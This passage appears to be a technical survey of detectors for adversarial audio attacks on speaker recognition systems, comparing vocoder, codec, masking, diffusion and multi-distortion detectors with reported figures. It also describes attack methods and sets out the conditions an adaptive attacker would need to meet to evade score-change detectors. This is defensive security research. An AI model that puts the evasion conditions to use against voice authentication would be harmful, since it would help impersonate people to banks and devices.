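# Model-agnostic and model-querying detectors of adversarial examples in speaker recognition

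## Speaker recognition, adversarial audio and what a detector can see

Speaker recognition software works out who is speaking from the sound of the voice. Banks use it to authenticate callers, smart devices use it to personalise their services, and forensic examiners use it to compare recordings. Like other machine learning systems, these systems can be fooled by a small, deliberately computed change to their input. The change is often too faint for a listener to notice, but it can make the system name the wrong person. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) dates the first successful attack of this kind on speaker recognition to 2018. One defence leaves the recogniser unchanged and adds a detector, a separate test that flags suspicious recordings so that the system can refuse them.

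Model-querying detectors run the recogniser, usually several times, and use its output as evidence. Input-only detectors judge the audio without running the recogniser, so they are often called "model-agnostic". An input-only detector may still work better with some recognisers than with others, because of how recognisers produce their scores and how attackers exploit them.

### From two recordings to a decision

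A speaker recognition system stores a compact numerical description of the speech a user supplies at enrolment. When somebody later presents a test recording, the system computes the same kind of description and measures how close the two descriptions are.

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness for Speaker Verification by Self-Supervised Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides speaker verification into three steps. Feature extraction turns the waveform into a sequence of acoustic features, which roughly record how much energy each frequency band carries in successive slices of a few hundredths of a second. A model then condenses the sequence into a single vector, the embedding. The model is trained to place recordings of the same person close together and recordings of different people far apart. Finally, a scoring function compares the enrolment embedding with the test embedding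 and returns one number, the score.

The usual scoring function is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. Many systems first scale every embedding to length 1, so that all voices lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Scores Know Bob's Voice*). A score of 1 then means the two embeddings are identical, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The recogniser accepts the speaker if f(e, x) ≥ τ, where f(e, x) is the score the whole pipeline gives to enrolment recording e and test recording x, and τ is the acceptance threshold.

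Operators choose the threshold τ, and raising it admits fewer impostors but rejects more rightful users. A common reference point is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where both errors are equally frequent. Without any attack, the two recognisers that Wu and colleagues built had EERs of 5.93% and 8.39% on VoxCeleb1, a public collection of speech clips from 1,251 people.

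This accept-or-reject task is speaker verification, in which the user claims an identity and the system checks the claim. In speaker identification, the system decides which of several enrolled speakers is talking. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two versions of identification. Closed-set identification always names the enrolled speaker with the highest score, however low. Open-set identification does so only if that score reaches the threshold, and otherwise rejects the recording. The difference between verification and identification matters for detection because verification yields one score per recording, while identification can yield one for every enrolled speaker.

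### Adversarial audio and the attacker's access

An attacker who wants to pass as somebody else starts from an ordinary recording x and adds a perturbation δ. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, state the conditions for success:

- f(e, x) < τ: the recogniser rejects the original recording.
- f(e, x + δ) ≥ τ: the recogniser accepts the altered one.
- |δ| < ε: the perturbation stays below a fixed bound.

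The bound usually limits how much any single sample of the waveform can change. This only roughly approximates inaudibility, because distortion is easier to hear in some parts of a signal than in others. An attacker can also push a rightful user's score below τ.

Very small perturbations are enough to defeat a speaker recogniser. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*, Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021) attacked a recogniser with an EER of 2.88%. The EER rose to 74.04% at their smallest perturbation bound and to 99.33% at a bound four times as large. These rates are worse than the 50% expected from random guessing because the attack both raised impostors' scores and lowered rightful users' scores. At the larger bound, this reversed almost all of the recogniser's decisions.

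The term "adversarial audio" includes failed attacks, since a detector has to judge every perturbed recording, whether or not it fools the speaker recognition system. It excludes replayed recordings and cloned voices, which have no small perturbation to find. This distinction is becoming less clear, however. The method that Hwang and colleagues published in 2026 generates a new voice instead of altering an existing recording, and it impersonated enrolled speakers in up to 91.65% of cases after only 50 score queries. A detector built for small perturbations may miss such speech.

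Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the recogniser. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the recogniser's architecture and parameters, and can directly calculate how each small change to the audio would affect the score. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the audio in many small steps, each in the direction that most helps the attack. After every step, it reduces the total change to ε if it exceeds that limit.

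A score-based attacker cannot see a recogniser's internals and learns only from the scores it returns. FakeBob, introduced by Chen and colleagues, uses those scores to estimate which changes help and what the unknown acceptance threshold is. It reached the attacker's chosen identity in 99% of attempts on three open-source recognisers. On Talentedsoft, a commercial system, it succeeded every time with fewer than 2,500 queries on average, although Hwang and colleagues put the number needed for verification at 10,000 or more. Cloud services return scores so that customers can set their own risk policies, and Hwang and colleagues point out that some back-end responses contain the score even when the user's screen shows only "accept" or "reject".

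An attacker who can see neither the target recogniser's internals nor its scores can compute the perturbation on a different recogniser, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. This transfer attack succeeds often enough to be a threat, but much less reliably than an attack computed on the target itself. Much of the argument for input-only detection depends on transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues object that detectors which monitor the recogniser's score often assume the attacker computed the perturbation on that same recogniser. If the attacker used a surrogate, the score may behave differently.

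Attacks also differ in how the audio reaches the recogniser. In an over-the-line attack, the recogniser receives the altered audio directly as a digital file, with no further distortion. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the audio and a microphone records it, so echo, background noise and the equipment distort the perturbation. This makes attacks less effective, but they can still succeed. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to simulate playback and re-recording, then computed perturbations that allow for the distortion. This raised success rates by an average of 17.8 percentage points, and at least 33.5% of their attacks still worked over the air. Playback also alters genuine speech, so if a detector was tuned on clean files, both genuine and adversarial recordings will differ from the audio it was tuned on.

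### Four things "model-agnostic" can mean

Detectors differ in the information they need. The most demanding designs read the recogniser's internal activations, the intermediate values its network computes on the way to an embedding. Only someone who holds the model can supply these. A larger group needs scores, which an ordinary interface may provide. One example is the vocoder detector of Wu, Hsu and their co-workers, which rebuilds the recording with a speech synthesiser and measures the score change, the absolute difference between the recogniser's scores before and after. Some designs can work with decisions alone, but they lose considerable information because a score can fall a long way without crossing the threshold τ. Input-only detectors use only the audio.

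Classifying a detector by its inputs shows whether it queries the recogniser at test time. It doesn't show whether building the detector required a recogniser, whether the detector assumes a particular attack algorithm, or whether it can be attached to any recogniser. The term "model-agnostic" often obscures these three distinctions, although in practice a detector can be agnostic in one of these senses and not in another.

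*LMD* (2022) reasonably describes its detector as attacker-independent, since the detector's neural network trains only on genuine speech. But the detector still depends on the recogniser it protects, because the training objective includes the change in that recogniser's score, and the finished detector needs the recogniser's scores for every recording it tests.

A detector can be portable across many models and still need to query one. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023) built DistriBlock for speech recognition, the related task of transcribing words. It examines the probabilities that a transcription system assigns to each possible next token, so it works with any system that outputs them. In speaker recognition, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) present FraudWhistler as plug-and-play, but it also queries the recogniser it protects.

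A detector that never queries a recogniser may still do worse on attacks computed against recognisers missing from its training data. In *Unraveling Adversarial Examples against Speaker Identification*, Joshi, Thebaud and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier to separate genuine from adversarial audio, using attacks computed against several recognisers, and another to name the recogniser that an attack had targeted. The second classifier was right 72.28% of the time with four candidates, whereas guessing would be right 25% of the time if the candidates were equally common. Adversarial audio evidently carries traces of the model on which the attacker computed it, and a detector can learn those traces from its training data. This is probably the most important reason to treat "does not query" and "generalises across recognisers" as separate properties.

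| Detector | Runs without the recogniser | Built without a recogniser | Needs no attack examples | Can attach to another recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder detector, Wu and colleagues | No | Partly: the vocoder yes, the detection threshold no | Yes | Yes, with a new detection threshold |
| *LMD* | No | No | Yes | Training is tied to one recogniser |
| FraudWhistler, Wang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
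| Attack classifier, Joshi and colleagues | Yes | No: the training attacks come from recognisers | No | Yes |
| CODA-OCC, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CODA-OCC, in the last row, is the detector that accompanies the over-the-air study. It learns the characteristics of genuine speech and flags audio that departs from them. The table lists each design's requirements but not its performance. Lan and colleagues place attack-agnostic defences in their highest class of generality because such defences can in theory resist any attack. A detector trained without attack examples cannot overfit to them, but it may still miss attacks in practice.

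In what follows "model-agnostic" has its narrowest sense, no query at test time, and is interchangeable with "input-only".

### False alarms and misses

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of genuine audio that it flags as adversarial, and its miss rate is the share of adversarial audio that it fails to flag. Most detectors output a suspicion score and flag a recording when that score passes a detection threshold, which is separate from the recogniser's acceptance threshold τ. Moving the detection threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, and the detector's EER is the rate at which they are equal. *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification* (2020) reports separate EERs for the recogniser and the detector, so a reader has to check which one each number refers to. Many papers also give the area under the curve (AUC), which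 summarises performance over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

In speaker verification, FAR is the false acceptance rate (impostors admitted) and FRR is the false rejection rate (rightful users refused). Wu, Li and their co-authors use the same abbreviations for their detector. Their detection FAR is the share of adversarial recordings whose suspicion score falls below the detection threshold. This is a miss rate, so reading FAR as "false alarm rate" reverses the results. The false alarm rate is their FRR, the share of genuine recordings that score at or above the threshold.

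An EER allows quick comparison between detectors but is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in deployment. Suppose a service receives 100,000 recordings, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector operates at an EER of 10%. The detector catches 90 attacks but also flags 9,990 genuine recordings, so fewer than one flag in a hundred points to a real attack. For deployment, it makes more sense to fix a tolerable false alarm rate first and then measure how many attacks the detector catches. The vocoder study does this, with false alarm rates from 5% down to 0.1%. Setting the detector's threshold this way also requires only genuine audio, which operators already have, and no samples of future attacks.

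The detector and recogniser also work in series. A rightful user gets in only if the recogniser accepts the voice and the detector does not flag it, so the detector's false alarms add to the recogniser's own rejections. An impersonation must also pass both. If the detector misses an attack whose score is below τ, the recogniser still rejects it, but the attack counts as a miss. Many transfer attacks fail on the target, so the miss rate can make a system look more vulnerable to them than it is.

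### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker's access to the recogniser is independent of their knowledge of the detector. An unaware attacker doesn't know that a detector is in use, but may know every parameter of the recogniser. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and tries to evade it and fool the recogniser with the same recording. Lan and colleagues call resistance to unaware attackers the minimum requirement for a workable defence. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) left unaware attackers out of its experiments because tests against them overestimate how well a defence works.

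That caution comes largely from research on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven earlier papers against attackers who were unaware of the detector, attackers who knew its design but not its parameters, and attackers who knew both. Six detectors were significantly less effective than believed even against unaware attackers. All ten failed to some degree against attacks made for the specific detector. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

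One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested closely resembles an input-only audio detector. It is a separate network that classifies an image as natural or adversarial. On small pictures of handwritten digits, it identified attacks with 98% accuracy when the adversary did not know about it. A fully informed adversary evaded it every time, with a perturbation only about a tenth larger than was needed to fool an undefended system. On colour photographs, even against an unaware adversary, it had to flag 40% of natural images to catch 70% of attacks. Carlini and Wagner also broke the detectors without access to their parameters, so keeping the parameters secret gave limited protection.

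These 2017 results show that a high detection rate against attackers who don't know about the detector is, by itself, weak evidence of security. They also give no reason to think that a detector is safer because it never queries the model it protects. The experiments used images, so they do not show that every audio detector will fail in the same way.

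## Comparing the recogniser's score before and after the audio is rebuilt

Audio is adversarial because of its effect on the recogniser. A perturbation doesn't need any particular sound or spectrum, so an attacker who learns that a detector looks for one acoustic trace can try to compute a perturbation without it. But the perturbation must still affect the recogniser's score, or the attack fails. The best argument for model-querying detection is that it measures this effect directly, on the recogniser the attacker has to fool.

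The difficulty is that the effect is a difference from a recording the detector never receives. An attack changes the score by f(e, x + δ) − f(e, x), but the system gets only x + δ. Score-change detectors therefore make a substitute for x. They pass the received audio through some process R that ought to destroy the perturbation and keep the voice, then score the result. For a received recording y, the score change is

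d = |f(e, y) − f(e, R(y))|

When y is adversarial, the difference inside the bars has two parts:

f(e, x + δ) − f(e, R(x + δ)) = [f(e, x + δ) − f(e, x)] + [f(e, x) − f(e, R(x + δ))]

The first bracket is the attack's effect, and the second is the error from using rebuilt audio in place of the original. For genuine audio the first bracket is zero, so d contains only rebuilding error. The method can fail if R damages voices, because genuine recordings then show large score changes too. It can also fail if R leaves the perturbation intact, because the rebuilt copy then gets the same false score as the received audio and the two brackets cancel.

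Developers train speech models on varied, noisy recordings, so ordinary disturbances barely change their output. An adversarial perturbation is more fragile because it depends on precise values across thousands of audio samples. Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018), in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, used this difference to detect attacks on a model that recognises single spoken words. They added increasing amounts of random noise until the model changed its answer, and flagged recordings that needed unusually little. Their best version combined noise across the whole spectrum with noise in four separate frequency bands. It detected 93.5% of attacks, and 91.8% of the recordings it flagged were adversarial. On their test set of 856 adversarial and 900 genuine recordings, this is a false alarm rate of about 8%.

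Noise flooding needs only the model's decisions, but it needs many of them for each recording, and Rajaratnam and Kalita used known attacks to set their threshold. Detectors for speaker recognition can use the recogniser's score instead of its decisions. Some score many distorted copies of a recording, but the simplest use only one.

### The neural vocoder detector

A vocoder turns a spectrogram, a map of a sound's energy over time and frequency, back into a waveform. Neural vocoders learn to do this from recordings. The detector of Wu and colleagues uses one as follows:

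1. The recogniser scores the received recording against the enrolment recording, giving s.
2. The detector converts the recording into a mel-spectrogram, which keeps only the energy in 80 frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing is. The vocoder generates a new waveform from it.
3. The recogniser scores the new waveform against the same enrolment recording, giving s′.
4. The detector computes d = |s − s′| and flags the recording if d exceeds the detection threshold.

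The absolute value is there because an attack may raise an impostor's score or lower a rightful user's.

To set the threshold, the operator chooses a tolerable false alarm rate and computes the score change d for a large set of genuine recordings. With 10,000 recordings and a tolerable rate of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th largest value of d. The chosen rate holds only for audio that resembles these recordings, and a different recogniser needs a new threshold because its scores change by different amounts.

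Wu and colleagues tested the detector on the 37,720 enrolment-test pairs of the VoxCeleb1 test set. Their recogniser was a variant of the x-vector system, a common neural design. They trained the vocoder, Parallel WaveGAN, on separate VoxCeleb1 recordings for about five days. They attacked the recogniser with the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD that starts from the unaltered recording. The attacker had white-box access to the recogniser but did not know about the detector. Each step changed a sample by at most 1, and the total change was limited to 5, 10, 15 or 20. These values are apparently in 16-bit audio units, which run from −32,768 to 32,767.

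At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 81.60% of attacks at the smallest bound, 94.76% at a bound of 10 and 98.92% at a bound of 20. At 0.1%, it caught 68.58% at the smallest bound and 96.04% at the largest. Faint attacks are the hardest to catch because they change the score least. Even the faintest in this study reversed most of the recogniser's decisions.

A rebuilding method that is useless for cleaning audio can still be good at detection. At a bound of 10, rebuilding lowered the recogniser's EER on attacked audio from 90.57% to 52.20%, which is still no better than guessing. But detection relies on the change in score, and the score can fall a lot even when the recogniser still accepts the impostor.

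Wu and colleagues also tested the detector on recordings with random Gaussian noise instead of a computed perturbation. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it flagged 0.97% of them, about the same rate as for clean speech. Wu and colleagues give no details of the noise, but the result fits the argument for querying the recogniser, because the detector responded only to changes that affected the recogniser.

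### Why rebuilding drops the perturbation and keeps the voice

Wu and colleagues attribute their results to the vocoder's training. The vocoder learned which waveforms belong to which spectrograms from genuine speech alone, so when it receives a slightly corrupted spectrogram, it should generate something close to the genuine speech underneath. A genuine recording already resembles the training data and should come through almost unchanged.

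The paper's comparison supports only the part of its claim about genuine recordings. Griffin-Lim is a classical, untrained algorithm that searches for a waveform that fits a given spectrogram. From mel-spectrograms, it lowered the recogniser's EER at a bound of 10 to 49.76%, slightly lower than the vocoder did. From full spectrograms, which keep finer frequency detail, it lowered the EER only to 66.73%. Much of the perturbation therefore seems to disappear when the mel-spectrogram merges neighbouring frequencies, before the vocoder runs. Removing that much doesn't appear to require knowledge of genuine speech.

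The vocoder outperforms Griffin-Lim mainly because it changes the scores of genuine recordings less. At a bound of 10 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 88.60% of attacks, against 59.66% for Griffin-Lim with mel-spectrograms. Both weakened the attack about equally, so the gap must come mostly from the genuine recordings. Because Griffin-Lim shifts their scores more, the operator has to set a higher detection threshold, and more attacks stay below it.

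A simple smoothing filter failed in the opposite way. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 68.57% of the faintest attacks but only 34.54% of the strongest. Strong perturbations probably survived the smoothing, so the score was about equally wrong before and after.

The vocoder's training data also affects detection. Wu and colleagues trained a second copy of the vocoder on a different collection, with six languages and more than 600 speakers. With this copy, detection fell from 94.76% to 88.77% at a bound of 10 and 1% false alarms, and from 68.58% to 53.18% at the smallest bound and 0.1% false alarms. These drops are larger than their conclusion that the method is more or less independent of the dataset suggests.

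### Replacing the vocoder with a neural codec

A neural codec compresses audio for storage or transmission. Its encoder turns each short slice of sound into a vector, then replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. Many codecs repeat the replacement step several times, with each round encoding the error left by the previous one. A decoder turns the chosen entries back into sound.

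This replacement, called quantisation, removes any perturbation that shifts a slice's vector too little to change the nearest entry. The decoder then receives exactly what it would have received from the original recording. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Codec-based Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification*, argue that codecs discard redundant information, including perturbations designed to be imperceptible. They changed only the rebuilding step of the vocoder detector's procedure.

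They tried 15 variants of six open-source codecs. The best was a version of Descript Audio Codec (DAC) that uses 12 rounds of quantisation and 6 kilobits per second. Their recogniser's error rates without any defence match those in the vocoder study almost exactly, so the detection rates are comparable:

| Rebuilding method | 1% false alarms, bound 5 | 1% false alarms, bound 10 | 0.1% false alarms, bound 5 | 0.1% false alarms, bound 10 |
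|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 90.97% | 97.90% | 83.29% | 95.23% or 95.73% |
| FunCodec, best variant | 86.31% | 96.32% | 76.40% | 92.39% |
| Vocoder trained on VoxCeleb1 | 81.60% | 94.76% | 68.58% | 88.60% |
| Vocoder trained on six languages | 70.15% | 88.77% | 53.18% | 78.24% |
| Griffin-Lim, mel-spectrogram | 56.07% | 75.04% | 40.98% | 59.66% |
| Griffin-Lim, full spectrogram | 56.37% | 70.62% | 34.28% | 44.72% |

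Chen and colleagues give two slightly different figures for DAC in the last column, but both are much better than the vocoder's. The gain is largest against faint attacks at low false alarm rates, where the vocoder performed worst.

DAC removes more of the perturbation than the vocoder without doing more harm to genuine voices. At a bound of 10, DAC lowered the recogniser's EER on attacked audio to 29.31%, compared with 52.20% for the vocoder. The EER on genuine audio was 3.32% after DAC and 3.39% after the vocoder. FunCodec's EERs were close to the vocoder's on both attacked and genuine audio, yet it detected more attacks. An EER depends on how scores rank across a set of trials, so it is only a rough guide to how far each score moves.

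Other codecs did much worse. At a bound of 10 and 1% false alarms, AcademiCodec and AudioDec caught between 71% and 74% of attacks, and EnCodec caught 31.83%. The EnCodec variant used only two rounds of quantisation and 1.5 kilobits per second, and the score changes it produced for genuine and adversarial audio overlapped heavily. Compression that severe probably removes much of the voice along with the perturbation. Bit rate doesn't fully explain the differences, because AudioDec's was slightly higher than that of the best DAC variant.

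The poor EnCodec result is also weak evidence about EnCodec in general. Chen and colleagues include another EnCodec result in their comparison with *Scalable Ensemble-based Detection Method against Adversarial Attacks for speaker verification* (2023), which studied purifiers, methods that try to clean audio before the recogniser scores it. In that comparison, EnCodec caught 95.90% of attacks at a bound of 15 and a 1% false alarm rate. The larger bound can hardly explain such a large difference, so the codec's settings probably do. An operator would have to test the exact codec and configuration.

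The 2023 study found that purifiers have difficulty removing perturbations without also hurting performance on genuine speech, so it also used them for detection and combined several into an ensemble. In the codec paper's comparison, at a perturbation bound of 15 and a 1% false alarm rate, the 2023 ensemble caught 98.63% of attacks, while DAC alone caught 99.32%.

### Training the rebuilding step for detection

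Vocoders and codecs are built to produce good-sounding audio. Their training doesn't directly reward keeping a recogniser's score steady on genuine speech or destroying adversarial perturbations. The learnable mask detector in *LMD* has a training objective designed for these two purposes.

The method is based on the assumption that a perturbation spreads fairly evenly over the spectrogram, while information about the speaker is concentrated in certain parts. Removing the uninformative parts should therefore weaken the attack far more than it degrades the voice. A neural network computes a mask M from the spectrogram. The mask is a grid of weights that multiply the spectrogram's cells, so 0 deletes a cell and 1 keeps it. The detector then turns the masked spectrogram back into audio and computes the score change as before.

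Training minimises

L = ‖M‖₁ + λₛ max(0, |s − s′| − m) + λ_b ‖M ⊙ (1 − M)‖²

The first term is the sum of the mask's weights, so reducing it deletes more of the spectrogram. The second penalises any score change larger than a margin m, which was 0.05 in the main experiments. The third pushes each weight towards 0 or 1, because the element-by-element product M ⊙ (1 − M) is zero only at those values. The constants λₛ and λ_b set the relative importance of the terms. The network therefore learns to delete as much as it can from genuine speech while changing the score by no more than about 0.05.

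The scores s and s′ come from the recogniser that the detector will protect. The training signal passes back through this recogniser, so the developer needs to calculate how its score responds to small changes in the audio. The finished detector needs only the scores, so a company that rents a recogniser through an interface returning nothing else could run the detector but couldn't train it this way.

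The best mask may depend on the recogniser. *LMD* also tests a simple hand-designed mask that deletes the highest frequencies, and uses an automatic search to choose how many. The average number deleted was 79 of 257 frequency bins for one recogniser, ECAPA-TDNN, and 120 for the other, Fast-ResNet34. A mask tuned to Fast-ResNet34 could therefore remove sound that ECAPA-TDNN relies on.

The experiments cover 12 types of attack on these two recognisers, combining three algorithms, two goals (impersonating somebody or evading recognition) and two levels of access (white-box or transfer). The algorithms are BIM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that passes the acceptance threshold by a chosen margin. The experimenters added white noise to the genuine recordings at the same relative level as the perturbations, so that a detector couldn't succeed just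 by detecting noise.

In the white-box tests, near-binary masks gave detection EERs of 0.8% on ECAPA-TDNN and 1.5% on Fast-ResNet34 against 50-step BIM, compared with 1.3% and 1.7% for the vocoder detector. Against five-step BIM on ECAPA-TDNN, the EER rose to 16.1% with near-binary masks and 11.5% with the vocoder. A version without the third training term, whose mask weights can take any value from 0 to 1, did better on this faint attack, at 7.7%, but worse on strong ones, reaching 13.6% against 200-step BIM on Fast-ResNet34. Its masks left those strong attacks almost untouched, with the recogniser's own EER on the masked audio still at 99.40%, so it apparently failed in the same way as the smoothing filter.

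*LMD* presents its method as better than five baselines, including the vocoder detector. This holds for many of the EERs, but the vocoder detected more of the BIM attacks at every fixed false alarm rate reported. At 1% false alarms, it caught 93.15% on ECAPA-TDNN and 91.05% on Fast-ResNet34, compared with 91.07% and 89.50% for the near-binary mask. Training the rebuilding step around the target recogniser seems to have helped little when false alarms have to be kept low. Every detector in the study performed much closer to chance against the transfer attacks.

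None of the experiments tests a mask network on a recogniser that was not used to train it, so whether the learned mask carries over is unknown. The vocoder was trained without a recogniser and worked about equally well with the two recognisers in *LMD*. Its rebuilding step is portable in that sense, but the detection threshold does not carry over between recognisers.

Even rescaling one recogniser's scores requires a new threshold. If a score s becomes a·s + b, the constant b cancels out and the size of the score change, d, becomes |a|d. The ranking of recordings stays the same, so the detection EERs do too, as *LMD* confirmed by rescaling ECAPA-TDNN's scores.

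### Diffusion models and added noise

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the score change but try to improve R. *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover clean data from noisy data in many small steps. Its Mask Diffusion Detector blanks out random patches of the mel-spectrogram and adds noise. The diffusion model then restores the spectrogram with the help of an automatic transcript, and a vocoder turns the result into audio.

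With 10% of the spectrogram masked, the detector caught 96.9% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and 98.0% at a 10% false alarm rate. The test used 1,000 recordings attacked with 50-step PGD on ECAPA-TDNN. The same model without masking caught 95.0% at a 5% false alarm rate, so masking 10% helped only slightly. Masking half the spectrogram reduced detection to 76.3%.

Bai and colleagues also retrained three codecs on the small collection of read speech they had used for their own model. At a 5% false-alarm rate, DAC then detected only 65.8% of attacks, and AcademiCodec 45.4%. On genuine speech, the recogniser's EER rose from 1.4% to 33.0% after DAC and to 51.4% after AcademiCodec, so these codecs no longer reproduced voices well enough to tell speakers apart. This seems a simpler explanation for the missed attacks than the paper's suggestion that codec-based detectors may lack robustness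 when training conditions are constrained. The results show how much a codec detector relies on large-scale training, which public codecs already have.

*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper led by the same researcher, compared score-change detection across several purifiers, again with 50-step PGD on ECAPA-TDNN. This time the codecs were used as their developers had released them. SpeechTokenizer caught 95.95% of attacks at 1% false alarms, compared with 59.9% at 5% when it had been retrained.

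That paper began from an observation about AudioPure, a purifier that adds noise to audio and then removes it with a diffusion model. Against a strong attack, the full process reduced the recogniser's EER from 69.35% to 3.85%. Adding the noise without removing it reduced the EER to 4.05%, so almost all the protection came from the noise.

Bai and colleagues then trained a network to choose the noise for each recording. In the detection test, this caught 96.60% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 94.55% for plain random noise. They trained the network on attacks computed against ECAPA-TDNN and used that recogniser in the training objective, so the detector needs both attack examples and close access to a recogniser. For detection alone, a gain of about two percentage points seems too small to justify these requirements.

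Plain noise disrupts a white-box perturbation nearly as well as the vocoder and codec do, which suggests that those detectors work mainly because the perturbation is fragile. The explanations given for them focus on what the rebuilding network has learned, either the patterns of genuine speech or the parts of a sound worth keeping. That knowledge does help keep genuine scores steady.

The learned noise also cleaned audio from attacks on three recognisers that its developers had not used in training. After cleaning, the EERs on attacked audio were between 0.70% and 2.90%. This suggests that the method may transfer to other recognisers, but the detection test covered only ECAPA-TDNN.

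### Attackers who know about the rebuilding step

The detection rates so far are for attackers unaware of the detector. *LMD* also tests ECAPA-TDNN against an adaptive attacker who knows the rebuilding step and computes the perturbation to fool the recogniser on the rebuilt audio. With 50-step BIM, 82.8% of these attacks succeeded on audio passed through the near-binary mask, but only 3.5% on the unmasked audio. The two scores still differed, now usually in the opposite direction, and the detection EER was 1.7%.

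The vocoder detector was less robust. Attacks computed through the vocoder succeeded 83.7% of the time on rebuilt audio and 69.2% on the audio as received. They raised the detector's EER to 12.5%, from 1.3% against the ordinary version of the attack.

*LMD* concludes that an adaptive attacker can't defeat the original and masked versions together. The experiment is too weak to establish that, because the attacker tried to fool the recogniser only on the rebuilt audio and had no reason to keep the two scores close. A more determined attacker would search for audio y that satisfies three conditions at once:

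- f(e, y) ≥ τ: the recogniser accepts the received audio.
- f(e, R(y)) ≥ τ: it also accepts the rebuilt copy.
- |f(e, y) − f(e, R(y))| stays at or below the detection threshold.

The attacker needs only the first and third conditions, but aiming for the second is a natural way to meet the third. The vocoder results suggest that this is feasible, since perturbations aimed only at the rebuilt copy also fooled the recogniser on the received audio in most cases. The adaptive tests that Bai and colleagues ran in 2026 likewise targeted only the score after purification. Until somebody tries the joint attack, the learnable mask's low EER is weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

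## Reading a pattern of scores from several distorted copies

If a detector rebuilds a recording only once, the attacker has only one additional score to control. FraudWhistler (Wang et al., 2024) has the recogniser score eight distorted copies. A perturbation that survives one kind of distortion may not survive another, so an attacker should find it harder to produce eight convincing score changes than one. The distortions are mostly ordinary audio processing, such as adding noise or echo, so the operator doesn't need a vocoder or another large network to make the copies.

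Like the rebuilding detectors, FraudWhistler relies on adversarial perturbations being fragile, so distortion should change the recogniser's score more for adversarial audio than for genuine speech. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) applied the same idea to images. It compared a model's prediction for an image with its predictions for simplified copies, and used the largest difference as evidence of an attack. FraudWhistler instead learns which patterns of change genuine speech produces across all the copies, and flags recordings that don't fit.

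### Choosing six distortions out of fifteen

Wang and colleagues first tried fifteen distortions on ECAPA-TDNN, using PGD attacks. For each distortion R, they measured how much further the score fell for adversarial audio x′ than for genuine audio x:

gap = [f(e, x′) − f(e, R(x′))] − [f(e, x) − f(e, R(x))]

The scores run from −1 to 1, so a gap of 0.6 is large. A repeat of the measurement used an adaptive attacker, who computed the perturbation to fool the recogniser on both the original and the distorted copy. A negative gap means the score fell less for adversarial audio than for genuine speech.

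| Distortion | Gap, unaware attacker | Gap, adaptive attacker | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.68 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Griffin-Lim rebuilding | 0.40 | 0.48 | No, too slow |
| Reverberation | 0.47 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Quantisation (coarser sample values) | 0.61 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Codec | 0.64 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Dropped frequency bands | 0.39 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Linear predictive coding | 0.17 | 0.16 | No, too slow |
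| Dropped stretches of time | 0.38 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Time shift | 0.11 | −0.001 | No |
| Pitch shift | 0.42 | −0.06 | No |
| Resampling | 0.34 | −0.09 | No |
| Clipping | 0.07 | −0.12 | No |
| Filtering | 0.18 | −0.16 | No |
| Speed change | 0.34 | −0.18 | No |
| Smoothing | 0.43 | −0.20 | No |

They kept the six distortions that still had a positive gap against the adaptive attacker and lengthened the running time by less than a quarter. Smoothing had the worst result against the adaptive attacker, though it would have looked useful in a test against only unaware attackers.

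The FraudWhistler paper states that the adaptive attacker removed much of the gap for every distortion except noise, but its table shows otherwise for Griffin-Lim and linear predictive coding, which rebuilds speech from a simple model of the vocal tract. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) also found linear predictive coding and rebuilding from a mel-spectrogram harder for an informed attacker to bypass than the other transformations it tested. Although *WaveGuard* studied speech recognition, the agreement suggests that FraudWhistler gave up some resistance to adaptive attackers in return for speed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the attacks on Griffin-Lim and linear predictive coding in the FraudWhistler study used approximate gradients and may have been weak.

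### From nine scores to one judgement

FraudWhistler judges a recording in five steps:

1. The recogniser scores the received recording. This is the reference score.
2. The detector makes eight copies. Two have added noise, at signal-to-noise ratios of 10 dB (the speech has ten times the power of the noise) and 1 dB (the two are almost equally strong). Two have quantised samples, at settings of 7 and 8, which are apparently bits per sample. The other four have simulated room echo, compression with the FLAC codec at 8 bits per sample, 50 to 150 short stretches removed, or 10 to 15 frequency bands removed.
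3. The recogniser scores each copy, and the detector subtracts the reference score. These eight differences keep their sign, so a rise and a fall look different.
4. The detector adds the gap between the two noise results and the gap between the two quantisation results. It also adds the variance, range, mean and maximum of the eight differences, which makes fourteen distinct numbers.
5. A one-class support vector machine classifies this list of numbers, the feature vector, as genuine or adversarial.

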